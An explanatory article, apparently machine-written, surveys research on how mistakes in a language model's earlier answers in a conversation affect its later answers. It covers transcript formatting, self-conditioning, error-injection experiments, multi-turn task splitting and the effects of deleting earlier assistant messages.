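# How a language model's earlier errors in a conversation affect its later answers

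## What does a model see of its own earlier answers?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting how a given text continues. To answer a message, the model processes the whole conversation so far, including any mistakes in its own earlier answers. Since at least 2023, researchers have been testing whether such mistakes make later answers worse, and several have found that they do. The reason is less clear. One proposal compares the effect to a weakness of human memory, in which people remember a claim but misjudge where they got it (psychologists call judging the source of a memory "source monitoring"). Knowing exactly what text reaches the model helps in assessing both the findings and the comparison.

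### One text, processed again at every turn

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short, frequent strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so the answer is produced one token at a time. Developers train a model on a huge body of text to make these predictions, then train it further on text laid out as conversations. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run openly available models, stresses that the model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens after this second stage.

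A conversation therefore has to become a single sequence, called the transcript. A formatting rule called a chat template creates it by joining the messages in order and putting a role tag before each one to show whether it came from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant (the model). The tags differ between models, even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were built from the same base model. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong tags makes performance drastically worse. The template usually adds an assistant tag at the end of the transcript, and the model writes the message that follows. If the programmer leaves out that last tag, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

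A language model has no separate record of having said something. Its earlier answers are tokens behind an assistant tag, and a developer can put words there that the model never produced. In a routine practice called "prefilling", the developer writes the opening of a reply, such as the first characters of a data file in the desired format, and the model continues from there. The tag is the same whoever wrote the text, though a model might in principle detect that the wording is unlike its own.

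The model also keeps nothing between turns. OpenAI's developer guide, *Conversation state*, describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the application has to send the earlier messages again with every new one. OpenAI can store the conversation instead, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input each time. Providers cache some of the computation for an unchanged opening, which saves time and money but doesn't change how the text influences the answer. The context window limits the number of tokens in one request, and was 128,000 tokens for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Unless the application trims or summarises the history, the model still receives a wrong answer from the second turn word for word at the fortieth.

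### Weights and transcript

During a conversation, a model can draw on its weights, which are numbers set by training that stay fixed throughout the conversation, and on the transcript. It can name the capital of France from its weights, but it can only get the name a user gave three messages ago from the transcript. Many questions involve both sources, and the two can conflict.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) deliberately used this division in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn, they named one or more of the words and asked for a running total. Because the dictionary was in the transcript, the models needed only the ability to look up a number and add it from their weights. Almost all models tested got the first step right nearly every time, so a wrong total later on is hard to attribute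 to missing knowledge.

Models can also pick up a task or a pattern from the transcript with no change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually reply with a French word. Developers rely on this when they put worked examples in a prompt. But models can also pick up patterns that nobody intended. Sinha and colleagues asked models to think step by step before answering, but left the written steps out of the recorded history. After a few turns the models stopped writing steps, although the instruction to do so was still in the transcript, because the history showed only bare answers. The experimenters had to put the steps back in. If the format of past answers can carry over to later ones, their inaccuracy might too. This is the idea behind self-conditioning,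 a rise in a model's error rate when its transcript contains more of its own errors.

Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer, usually in a separate section that the user sees only in summary or not at all. Whether this working is still available at the next turn depends on the model. When Sinha and colleagues tested reasoning versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, they removed the working from the history, leaving only the final totals. Commercial services long did much the same, but several have recently changed. According to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 models receive the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while its older models do not. (*Introducing GPT-5.6 series* announced that family for 9 July 2026.) Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their successors among the models that keep the working from all earlier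 turns. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, lose it once the user sends the next message.

When an older reasoning model makes an error, it later sees only the wrong answer, without the reasoning that led to it. A newer model may also see the faulty reasoning, which could help it find the mistake or could give it more to copy. A test of Qwen3 with its earlier reasoning removed can't show which effect is stronger. Anthropic states that keeping the reasoning doesn't harm performance, but its guide gives no figures for conversations that contain errors. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends keeping the full history when a task's goals and assumptions stay stable, and only the current turn when the earlier reasoning is no longer relevant.

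### Inherited and induced errors

Suppose a user asks for 17 + 26, and the assistant answers 33 because it didn't carry the one. If the user then asks it to add 10, the right answer is 53.

If the assistant answers 43, it has made an inherited error, because it added 10 correctly but started from the wrong number, 33. If it answers 45, or any other wrong number, it has made a new mistake that doesn't follow from the first. This is an induced error only if the 33 made it more likely. A single conversation can't show this, since the model might have made the same mistake anyway.

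Contamination covers both. It is the fall in the chance of a right answer that a false statement earlier in the transcript causes:

contamination = P(right answer | clean transcript) − P(right answer | same transcript with the false statement)

Suppose that 98 out of 100 runs end in 53 and two end in other wrong numbers when the transcript contains a correct 43. When it contains the 33 instead, 30 runs end in 53, 60 in 43 and ten in other wrong numbers. Contamination is 68 percentage points, the drop from 98 correct runs to 30. Sixty of those points are inherited, and eight are induced (the ten runs ending in other wrong numbers, minus the two that would have occurred anyway).

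Inherited and induced errors call for different explanations. A program that added perfectly would still make the inherited error every time if it were told to build on the last total, but its arithmetic would be no worse. An induced error means that the model has become less reliable at a step it could otherwise do. Inherited errors also accumulate in any long calculation, because one early mistake makes every later total wrong. An experimenter who marked only the totals would therefore find that errors follow errors, but couldn't tell whether the model had become less reliable.

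The same caution applies to a model's success rate over a whole task. If each step succeeds with a constant probability p, and the model never repairs a mistake, the chance of completing t steps without error is p^t. Sinha and colleagues use this to derive the task length at which the success rate falls to a level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, that length is about 69 steps. A model that is 99% reliable at every step will therefore fail more than half of all 70-step tasks, even if its mistakes have no effect on its later steps. Evidence that earlier errors cause later ones has to come from measuring the reliability of individual steps.

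To get at that, Sinha and colleagues use a measure they call turn accuracy. It asks whether the model updated its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. Applied to the wrong sum, it gives these verdicts:

| Answer after the wrong 33 | What happened | Marked against the true total | Turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | The model repaired the first error | Right | Wrong |
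| 43 | Inherited error | Wrong | Right |
| 45 | Possible induced error | Wrong | Wrong |

The middle row shows why the measure is needed. In the top row, the model notices its mistake and returns to the true total, but the definition counts this as a failure because the model changed the total by 20 when the user asked for 10. Where models often correct their errors, turn accuracy will therefore overstate the damage.

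The example has a flaw that real test sets can share. The number 43 is 33 + 10, but it is also the right answer to the original question. An assistant that redid the first sum without saying so and then failed to add 10 would give the same answer as one that had built on the error. Larger and more varied numbers make such coincidences rare. Sinha and colleagues drew their values from −99 to 99, partly so that a model with a wrong total would seldom get back to the right one by accident.

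### Injected and natural errors

Measuring contamination requires two transcripts that differ only in the false statement, and the simplest way to get them is to write the error into one. Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what fraction of them were wrong, and measured accuracy on a fixed later turn. Conversation length and the difficulty of that turn stay the same, so a drop in accuracy must come from the errors.

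In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) varied the role tag instead. In the simplest case, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the sentence "The answer is 3" appears either under the assistant's tag or at the end of the user's message. In Tsui's printed example, the model ends its turn without comment when the error is under its own tag, but explains that the answer is 2 when the error is in the user's message. The second reply shows that the model can produce the right answer, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it left the error uncorrected in the first.

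An injected error, such as saying that 1 + 1 is 3, may be one that the model being tested would never make, so its reaction may tell us little about how it would react to a plausible mistake of its own. Tsui's other two test sets partly address this problem. In one, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into 1,313 multi-step solutions to school mathematics problems. The other has 448 solutions in which a language model made the mistake itself, though usually a different model from the one being tested. Even so, Tsui treats the size of the resulting effect as a property of the controlled design, not as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

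Injecting errors is harder when the history contains written working. If the experimenter changes only the final answer, the steps before it still lead to the right one, so the experiment tests how the model handles a contradiction. Sinha and colleagues tried generating faulty steps by program, but had to decide whether each error should be in looking up a number or in adding it, where in the steps it should occur, and how often. They concluded that a fully controlled version was intractable and limited their main analysis to histories containing only final answers.

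Natural errors, the ones a model makes by itself, avoid these problems because they have the model's own wording and typical causes. But they tend to occur on hard questions. A conversation that contains one is likely to be about something the model handles badly, so more mistakes would follow even if the first had no influence. Counting the errors that follow an error will therefore overstate contamination. To measure contamination, an experiment has to hold the rest of the conversation fixed and change only the wrong answer, by correcting it, deleting it or moving it to another role tag.

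Tsui did the last of these with errors that models had made and left uncorrected. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors when the same text came from the user. That is a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch. The rest are ambiguous, because a model that misses an error whether the text is labelled as its own or the user's may not know the answer. Injected errors, chosen so that the model can clearly recognise them, remove this ambiguity but are less realistic.

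Tsui worked mainly with open models because most commercial services don't give experimenters enough control over the transcript to put an unfinished wrong answer under the assistant's tag. Access has narrowed further since then, and Anthropic says that Claude models from version 4.6 on reject such prefilled replies. An experimenter can still rewrite a finished answer from an earlier turn, but on the newest Claude models each block of working is tied to everything that came before it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, changing an earlier message can make the whole request fail or cause the service to drop the working that followed.

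## Do a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely?

Early evidence came from errors inside a single answer. In 2023, ChatGPT usually answered a yes-or-no question with "yes" or "no" and then explained, so if the first word was wrong, it went on to explain a wrong answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied these explanations in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT at the time.

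The researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. Each question in the third listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. Because the right answer was the same throughout each set, supporting a wrong one required a specific false claim that the researchers could check, such as an incorrect factorisation or a flight that wasn't on the list.

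The first token was "yes" or "no" in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Testing a large number for primality takes many steps in sequence, probably more than a model of this kind can carry out while producing one token, so the first word was often wrong. On average ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. (Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer cut these rates to 9% and 4%.)

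Zhang and colleagues then asked each model about its false claim alone, in a new conversation. GPT-4 had claimed that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745. When asked separately, it answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes this way, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

Those figures may overstate the models' ability to recognise their own false claims. For the prime numbers, the right reply to every check was "no", which a model inclined to say "no" would have given anyway. GPT-4 had already said "no" for three quarters of the same numbers when asked whether they were prime. The false explanations were also hard to avoid, because a model that has called a prime number "not prime" has no true factorisation to give and can only withdraw its answer or invent a factorisation. The second falsehood therefore resembles an inherited error. Testing whether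 a mistake makes a model less reliable at the next step requires steps that the model can still get right after the mistake.

### A running total over a hundred turns

The running-total task that Sinha and colleagues designed has such steps. Each of the 100 runs assigned new values to a dictionary of 100 words. In the basic version, the user named one word per turn, and the model replied with only the new total. The models came from the Qwen3 family and Google's open Gemma 3 family, and ranged from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Nearly all of them handled the first turn well, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

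Turn accuracy, which doesn't count inherited errors against the model, fell as the conversations went on. Excluding these errors matters because they are common in practical work. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, more than half of the failures came from problems specific to long sessions. The largest group of these was "cascade errors", where the current step was sound but relied on a wrong earlier result. Such errors make later results wrong, but they don't show that the model has become worse at analysing data.

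A fall in turn accuracy has two possible causes. Models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, whatever it contains, and they may also do worse because it contains their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by measuring turn accuracy at turn 100 after histories with different shares of injected errors.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so that loss must come from the history's length. When the researchers put wrong answers into the history, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, and it kept dropping as the share of wrong answers rose. Only the errors differed between these histories, so they must have caused the further drop, which is the main evidence for self-conditioning.

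Increasing model size removed the effect of conversation length but not that of earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell as the error rate in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues write at one point that scaling increases self-conditioning. Larger models could still be more accurate throughout, because a model that starts near 100% can lose more accuracy than a smaller one and still score higher.

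Turn accuracy counts repairs as failures, so repairs could account for some of the decline, though they are unlikely to explain much of it at turn 100. A full repair there would require the model to add up 100 values without writing anything down, and in tests of this kind of addition within a single turn, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 failed with more than six values. A model could still redo the last step or two, which would also count as a failure.

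The decline also depends on the task. The same models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a value, or only had to add two numbers that the user supplied. They became less accurate when they had to do both and keep a total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a counter that only goes up by one, and they stayed accurate. A long conversation therefore doesn't affect every skill equally, and tasks with very easy steps may show little decline.

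These results come from 2025 models that answered without reasoning first and could see the whole history. Qwen3's reasoning mode did not show the effect, and Gemma 3 stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from rewritten histories with no external environment, so the errors existed only as text. If an agent (a model that acts through software tools) books the wrong flight, the mistake is also in the airline's system, and the record of it in the transcript may be useful.

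### Constant and rising error rates

Self-conditioning changes how failures accumulate. If the success rate per step is a constant p, the chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. Sinha and colleagues call the task length at which this chance falls to one half the horizon length. It is roughly 0.69/(1 − p) when the error rate is small, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.5% per step extends the horizon from 69 steps to about 138, and raising it to 99.9% extends it to about 693.

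If the error rate rises, the horizon shrinks. Write λₜ for the chance of a first mistake at step t when there have been none before. The chance of t steps without a mistake is then

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ),

which equals p^t only if every λ is the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this general form and treats p^t as no more than a baseline. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per step, the odds of an unbroken run fall below one half at step 29 instead of step 69.

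Self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon, because the transcript contains none of the model's own mistakes until the first one occurs. Before then, the rate λₜ can grow because the conversation gets longer or the steps get harder, but not because of earlier errors. The 15-turn result for Qwen3-32B is therefore not evidence of self-conditioning. More than half of the runs contained a mistake by turn 15, so the model's average reliability per turn on error-free transcripts must have been below about 95.5%, the fifteenth root of one half.

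The effect appears only after the first mistake, so a test that stops there would miss it. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns until its first mistake and on 10% of turns afterward. Its chance of completing 100 turns without a mistake is 37%, the same as if the error rate had stayed at 1%. But the average number of mistakes in 100 turns rises from 1 to 4.3. Turn accuracy, averaged over many runs, falls from 99% at the first turn to 93% at the hundredth, because a growing share of runs already contain a mistake.

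Later accuracy also depends on whether a model can recover from its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple mathematical model in which a run moves between clean and contaminated states and sometimes fails permanently. The run's long-term survival depends mainly on how readily the system detects and repairs errors. In the example above, if the influence of past mistakes has a one-in-five chance of ending at every turn, turn accuracy settles at about 98.6% instead of falling to 93%.

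### Asking the same question again

In the running-total task, each turn has a new right answer. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler situation, in which the user repeats a question while the assistant's earlier wrong answers to it are still in the transcript.

In one study, researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43 problems about the geometry of common shapes. For each problem, they inserted a wrong answer under the assistant's tag, repeated the exchange, and then had the user ask again without hinting that anything was wrong. They usually used the model's own most frequent wrong answer, or a random whole number if the model never failed. Accuracy fell by an average of 37%. In a similar test with programming problems, five wrong answers lowered accuracy by 36%. Wrong suggestions from the user had effects of about the same size.

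For each model, the researchers picked 50 programming problems, from a set of 511, that the model had got wrong on its first try. The comparison with and without errors is still fair, since each model was tested on the same problems both times. But the result applies to second attempts at problems near or beyond a model's limits, so it is weak evidence of how much a stray error would harm a model on programs it normally writes correctly. The scores also can't be used to rank the models, because each had a different set of problems.

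The geometry problems had no such filter, so the researchers could test whether models held up better on problems they were already good at. They computed the rank correlation between each model's accuracy on the problems before and after the errors were injected. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order of the problems stayed the same, and 0 would mean that the earlier accuracy did not predict the later accuracy. The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. Nam and colleagues conclude that initial competence is a weak guide to robustness, which fits the result for GPT-4.1 much better than the one for Gemini.

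Several earlier errors reduced performance more than one did. The researchers gave three small open models six multiple-choice tests, varying the number of earlier wrong answers from one to five. Averaged over the tests, one wrong answer reduced performance by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five reduced it by 24% to 62%.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, the researchers also counted how many of each model's wrong answers matched the injected one. They had drawn the injected answer at random from the three wrong options, so a model that ignored it would match it in about a third of its errors. The share was higher than that in all seven models tested, and it grew with repetition. On 50 of the questions, they asked each model 50 times and computed the entropy of its answers, a measure of spread that is 2 when all four options are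 equally common and 0 when the model always picks the same one.

| Model | Wrong answers that copy the injected one, after 2 repeats | After 10 repeats | Entropy with no earlier answers | Entropy after 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 98% | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% | 75% | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.03 |
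| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 90% | 1.30 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 77% | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.02 |

After repeated errors in the transcript, these models' answers to the same question agreed with each other more but were right less often. This is a problem for people who ask a model something several times and treat agreement as a sign that the answers are right. The answers also agreed more when the injected answer was correct, so the models were drawn towards whatever answer was in the transcript, whether or not it was right.

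A rough calculation suggests that copying the injected answer accounts for nearly all the drop in accuracy in this test. Qwen3 4B answered 43% of the GPQA questions correctly on a first attempt and 17% after three injected errors. If about nine in ten of its wrong answers were then copies, in line with the measured shares for two and five repeats, copies made up about 73% of all its answers and the other two wrong options about 10%. With no errors in the transcript, those two options would have made up about 38% of all answers, or two thirds of the wrong ones. The injected answer replaced both right answers and other wrong ones, so the model had not become generally worse at science questions.

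The running-total experiment is better evidence for induced errors than the GPQA test, because a model that copies its earlier wrong answer hasn't made a new mistake. The copied answer isn't quite an inherited error either, since answering a repeated question doesn't require the model to build on its last reply. The repeated-question setup is also a little artificial, as few users ask an identical question five times without comment, and a person asked again might well take it as a hint to reconsider.

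An error can influence a model's later answer even if the model doesn't copy it outright. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a failed attempt at a problem and told them to check it before writing their own solution. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. The researchers represented each solution as a tree of operations and measured how similar two solutions were by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after a failed attempt were closer to it in structure than solutions written from scratch. Qwen3-32B's success rate on these puzzles fell from 78% to 43% when it was shown a failed attempt.

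The damage varied widely across the 11 models. On a selection of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one failed attempt in the transcript lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% to 82%, and it hardly changed on the previous year's problems. For each task, the failed attempts came from a pool written by three open models, so these results reflect the effect of wrong solutions in general, and only partly the effect of a model's own.

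### Why a run of errors proves little

In all the experiments since the running total, researchers changed the transcript. It is much easier to let a model talk and count how often one error follows another, and the results can look dramatic. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) had five models answer patients' messages from 238 conversations on a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions. Each model answered the messages in order, with its own earlier replies in the transcript, and GPT-4o compared its replies with the doctors' and graded them correct, partially correct or wrong. GPT-5 gave a wrong reply after 38.6% of its wrong replies but after only 6.3% of its correct ones. The other models gave a wrong reply after 35% to 44% of their wrong replies, 1.9 to 4.2 times the rate after correct ones. Munnangi and Savage write that a single wrong reply raises the probability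 of another.

The counts alone don't support that, because natural errors are more common in hard conversations, such as those about a rare disease or those in which the patient has left out something important.

Suppose a model answers two questions in each of 10,000 conversations. In 1,000 of them, both questions are hard, and the model has a 40% chance of getting each one wrong. In the other 9,000, both are easy, and the chance is 2%. Within a conversation, the two answers are independent, so an error in the first does not affect the second.

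The model gets the first question wrong in 580 conversations, 400 hard and 180 easy. It also gets the second question wrong in 164 of these (28%), 160 hard and about 4 easy. It gets the first question right in 9,420 conversations, 600 hard and 8,820 easy. It then gets the second question wrong in 416 of these (4.4%), 240 hard and about 176 easy.

In this example, errors are more than six times as common after a wrong answer as after a right one, even though no answer affects another. This happens because the first answer is evidence of whether the conversation is hard. The chance that it is hard is 69% after a wrong answer and 6% after a right one. Slightly different numbers bring the example close to GPT-5's results. If 12% of conversations are hard, with an error rate of 53%, and the rest have an error rate of 3%, the model's next answer is wrong after 38% of wrong answers and 6% of right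 ones.

*A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (Ding, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that models made some coding errors more often when the existing code already contained them. The models completed functions in 100,000 real Python files, and an automatic checker looked for errors in the results. When the existing code used an undefined name, a 2-billion-parameter model made the same kind of error in 26% of its completions, nearly eight times as often as when the existing code didn't have that error. For a string-formatting error, the ratio was over 200. The model may have picked up the errors from the file, but something else about the file could also explain both sets of errors, such as an unusual convention that the checker doesn't understand. Ding and colleagues present the figures as correlations, though they suspect that in-context learning is the cause.

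Reading failed runs by hand doesn't show whether earlier mistakes caused later ones either. Sinha and colleagues read annotated agent failures and judged that roughly 20% of those on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. In one of these, the agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results, but an agent that can't do the task might behave the same way even with its earlier failures removed. The researchers note that deciding which steps in such runs are correct is a matter of judgement, and give this as a reason for using a controlled task.

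A controlled comparison by Munnangi and Savage suggests that a model's own errors are not the main reason its later answers get worse, although their error counts suggest otherwise. They replaced all of a model's earlier answers with the doctors' and asked the follow-up questions again. If the model's own errors were the main cause, its scores should have recovered. Instead, GPT-5's average score on the third question fell from 59 to 50 out of 100, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also did worse. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved measurably, from 47 to 51. They conclude that scores decline mostly because follow-up questions are harder.

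That doesn't rule out contamination after the turns a model got wrong. The replacement removed a model's good answers along with its bad ones, and the new texts averaged 62 words, while GPT-5's own answers averaged 386. Removing GPT-5's errors may have helped it, but removing its useful detail may have hurt it more. An experiment could separate these effects by replacing only the wrong answers, with correct ones of similar length and style.

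## Does it happen in ordinary conversations, and does removing the earlier answers help?

Chatbot users more often start with a vague request and fill in the details over several messages than ask for a hundred running totals or repeat a question five times. A model that answers before it has the details will often be wrong, and its early answers stay in the transcript. Deleting those answers is a way to test whether they cause later errors, and is also the simplest remedy.

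### Tasks revealed piece by piece

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated more than 200,000 conversations, many of this kind. They split tasks that normally fit in one message across several. In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. The right answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 snowballs an hour. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three, and must then change its answer.

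GPT-4o-mini played the user, giving each task in pieces over several messages, and 15 models played the assistant. The models wrote Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, captions for tables and summaries of documents, and solved school maths problems. Their scores averaged 39% lower than when the first message contained the whole task. GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 71% on the maths problems and from 93% to 46% on the database queries. When all the pieces came as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of their original scores, so rewording the task into pieces explains little of the loss. The scoring favoured the split version, because a model got credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation.

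The models mainly became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared a model's best runs with its worst. The best runs scored 16% lower in split conversations than in single messages, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended heavily on how the conversation went.

The researchers suspect that answering too early lowers a model's score. On the maths and coding tasks, the average score was 31 when a model offered its first solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison may exaggerate the harm, because a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a right answer. If the researchers measured timing against the turns that actually took place, a right first answer always came at the end, so any first answer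 that came earlier had to be wrong.

Better evidence comes from a variant in which the user's last message restated every piece of the task. GPT-4o scored 77% with this message and 59% without it, compared with 91% when the same list opened a new conversation. The last message also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, so the earlier conversation probably caused the remaining 14-point gap. That conversation included both the user's scattered messages and the model's answers, so the variant can't fully separate their effects.

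Some of the loss comes from neglected documents rather than wrong answers. In the summary task, where the user supplied new documents at each turn, the models tended to neglect those from the middle of the conversation. By the eighth turn, 20% of their citations were to the newest documents and only 8% to those from the second turn.

Newer models do better on the simplest version of the problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of a set of school maths problems from a single message and 96% when the user revealed two of the details late. Its score fell to 80.5% when the user also changed two details and twice switched to a different task. On questions that required searching a collection of documents, late details alone lowered its score from 65% to 46%. These conversations were shorter than many of those in the 2025 study,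 so comparing the two studies doesn't directly measure progress.

Tack and colleagues also told GPT-5.5 at every turn exactly what the user currently wanted. In database tasks where the user switched tasks, this raised its score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request came in a single message. Losing track of the request therefore explains much of the loss. The remaining gap is only five of the 100 questions.

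The problem has persisted since then. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of question answering, GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest whether a question came in one message or was split across several, but splitting still lowered its score by an average of 5.4 points out of 100 when it could search for documents. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) likewise reports that leading models did worse when users clarified, rejected or revised something than in matched single-message tasks. A good score on single messages doesn't guarantee a small loss in longer conversations, according to *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which compared five models.

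### Deleting the assistant's messages

An experiment can isolate the effect of the model's own answers by deleting the assistant's messages and keeping the user's. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested this on split tasks like those of Laban and colleagues. The experiment kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn and had GPT-5-mini regenerate only the final answer. Without the assistant's earlier messages, the model's accuracy rose from 60% to 85% on maths, from 16% to 74% on code, from 4% to 32% on database queries and from 35% to 83% on tool calls.

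The researchers chose about 20 tasks of each kind that GPT-5-mini usually failed with the full history. Some of these would have been solved on another attempt anyway, so the gains are larger than they would be on typical tasks. A test on all 107 database tasks avoids this problem. In that test, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56% with the full history and 69% without its own messages.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues had already tried the same deletion on 103 split maths problems in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). The models recovered part of the accuracy they had lost. They solved some problems only after the deletion. In some of these, the model had earlier invented a detail and kept using it for several turns. In another, faulty reasoning from earlier turns had led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

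Deleting the earlier answers removes correct statements along with wrong ones, so an improvement means that those answers did more harm than good. Improvement is likely for split tasks, because the user's messages contain everything the model needs. But in real conversations, people often refer to what the assistant wrote.

### Real conversations

Huang and colleagues therefore also used 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Four models (Qwen3-4B, a small DeepSeek model, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2) answered each user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then compared the replies in pairs and judged which was better and which stayed closer to the topic.

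The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. The count includes models that did better with the reduced history and models that did slightly worse, which the researchers defined as a gap of at most ten percentage points between the confidence intervals.

| History the model received | Similar quality | Similarly on topic |
|---|---|---|
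| All user messages, and a one-sentence summary of each answer | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each answer | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| No history | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Dropping all the assistant's messages modestly reduced the quality of later answers, while shortening them usually did not. The earlier answers in this test came from the original conversations, so another model had written most of them. When each model instead saw its own earlier answers, dropping them often made little difference, and the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better without them.

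One reason the losses were small is that 36% of the later user messages were new requests that made sense on their own. Another 31% gave concrete feedback, such as asking for the code in Python instead of Java, which a model can often follow by starting again from the user's messages. The remaining 33% referred to earlier parts of the conversation without such detail, such as "And does George like it too?", which a model can't answer properly without context that shows what "it" means.

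These results all depend on an AI judge. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's verdicts on quality and agreed with 74, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. A preference between two replies is also a weaker measure than whether an answer is right. The choice of judge can matter too. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* compared its own method with plain deletion on WildChat conversations. GPT-5-mini preferred the paper's method, but in one check, three other AI judges preferred plain deletion on the same replies.

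### How often earlier answers cause trouble

Huang and colleagues also looked for what they call context pollution, where something from an earlier answer wrongly carries over into a later one. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations and flagged 104 of them, or 14%. At least one flagged reply appeared in 59 of the conversations. The researchers reviewed some of the flagged cases by hand. Their counts by type add up to 103:

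| Type | What carries over | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | An earlier approach or assumption, despite a new instruction | 39 |
| Code | Incorrect code, or syntax from a language the user no longer wants | 30 |
| False fact | An invented fact that the model repeats or relies on | 27 |
| Reasoning | A wordy pattern of reasoning or style | 6 |
| Formula | A formula that the model reuses incorrectly | 1 |

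In one conversation, a user asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP and later asked to switch to another method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. When it answered without the previous reply in its context, the code was right.

Contamination requires a false statement, so not all of this carry-over qualifies. The UMAP setting was fine where it first appeared, and a model that ignores a new instruction may be repeating something that was true. The clearest cases are the 27 false facts, which make up about 4% of the replies. Some of the code cases would also count. However, the check covers only carry-over that Claude Haiku 4.5 could spot, so it may have missed some cases.

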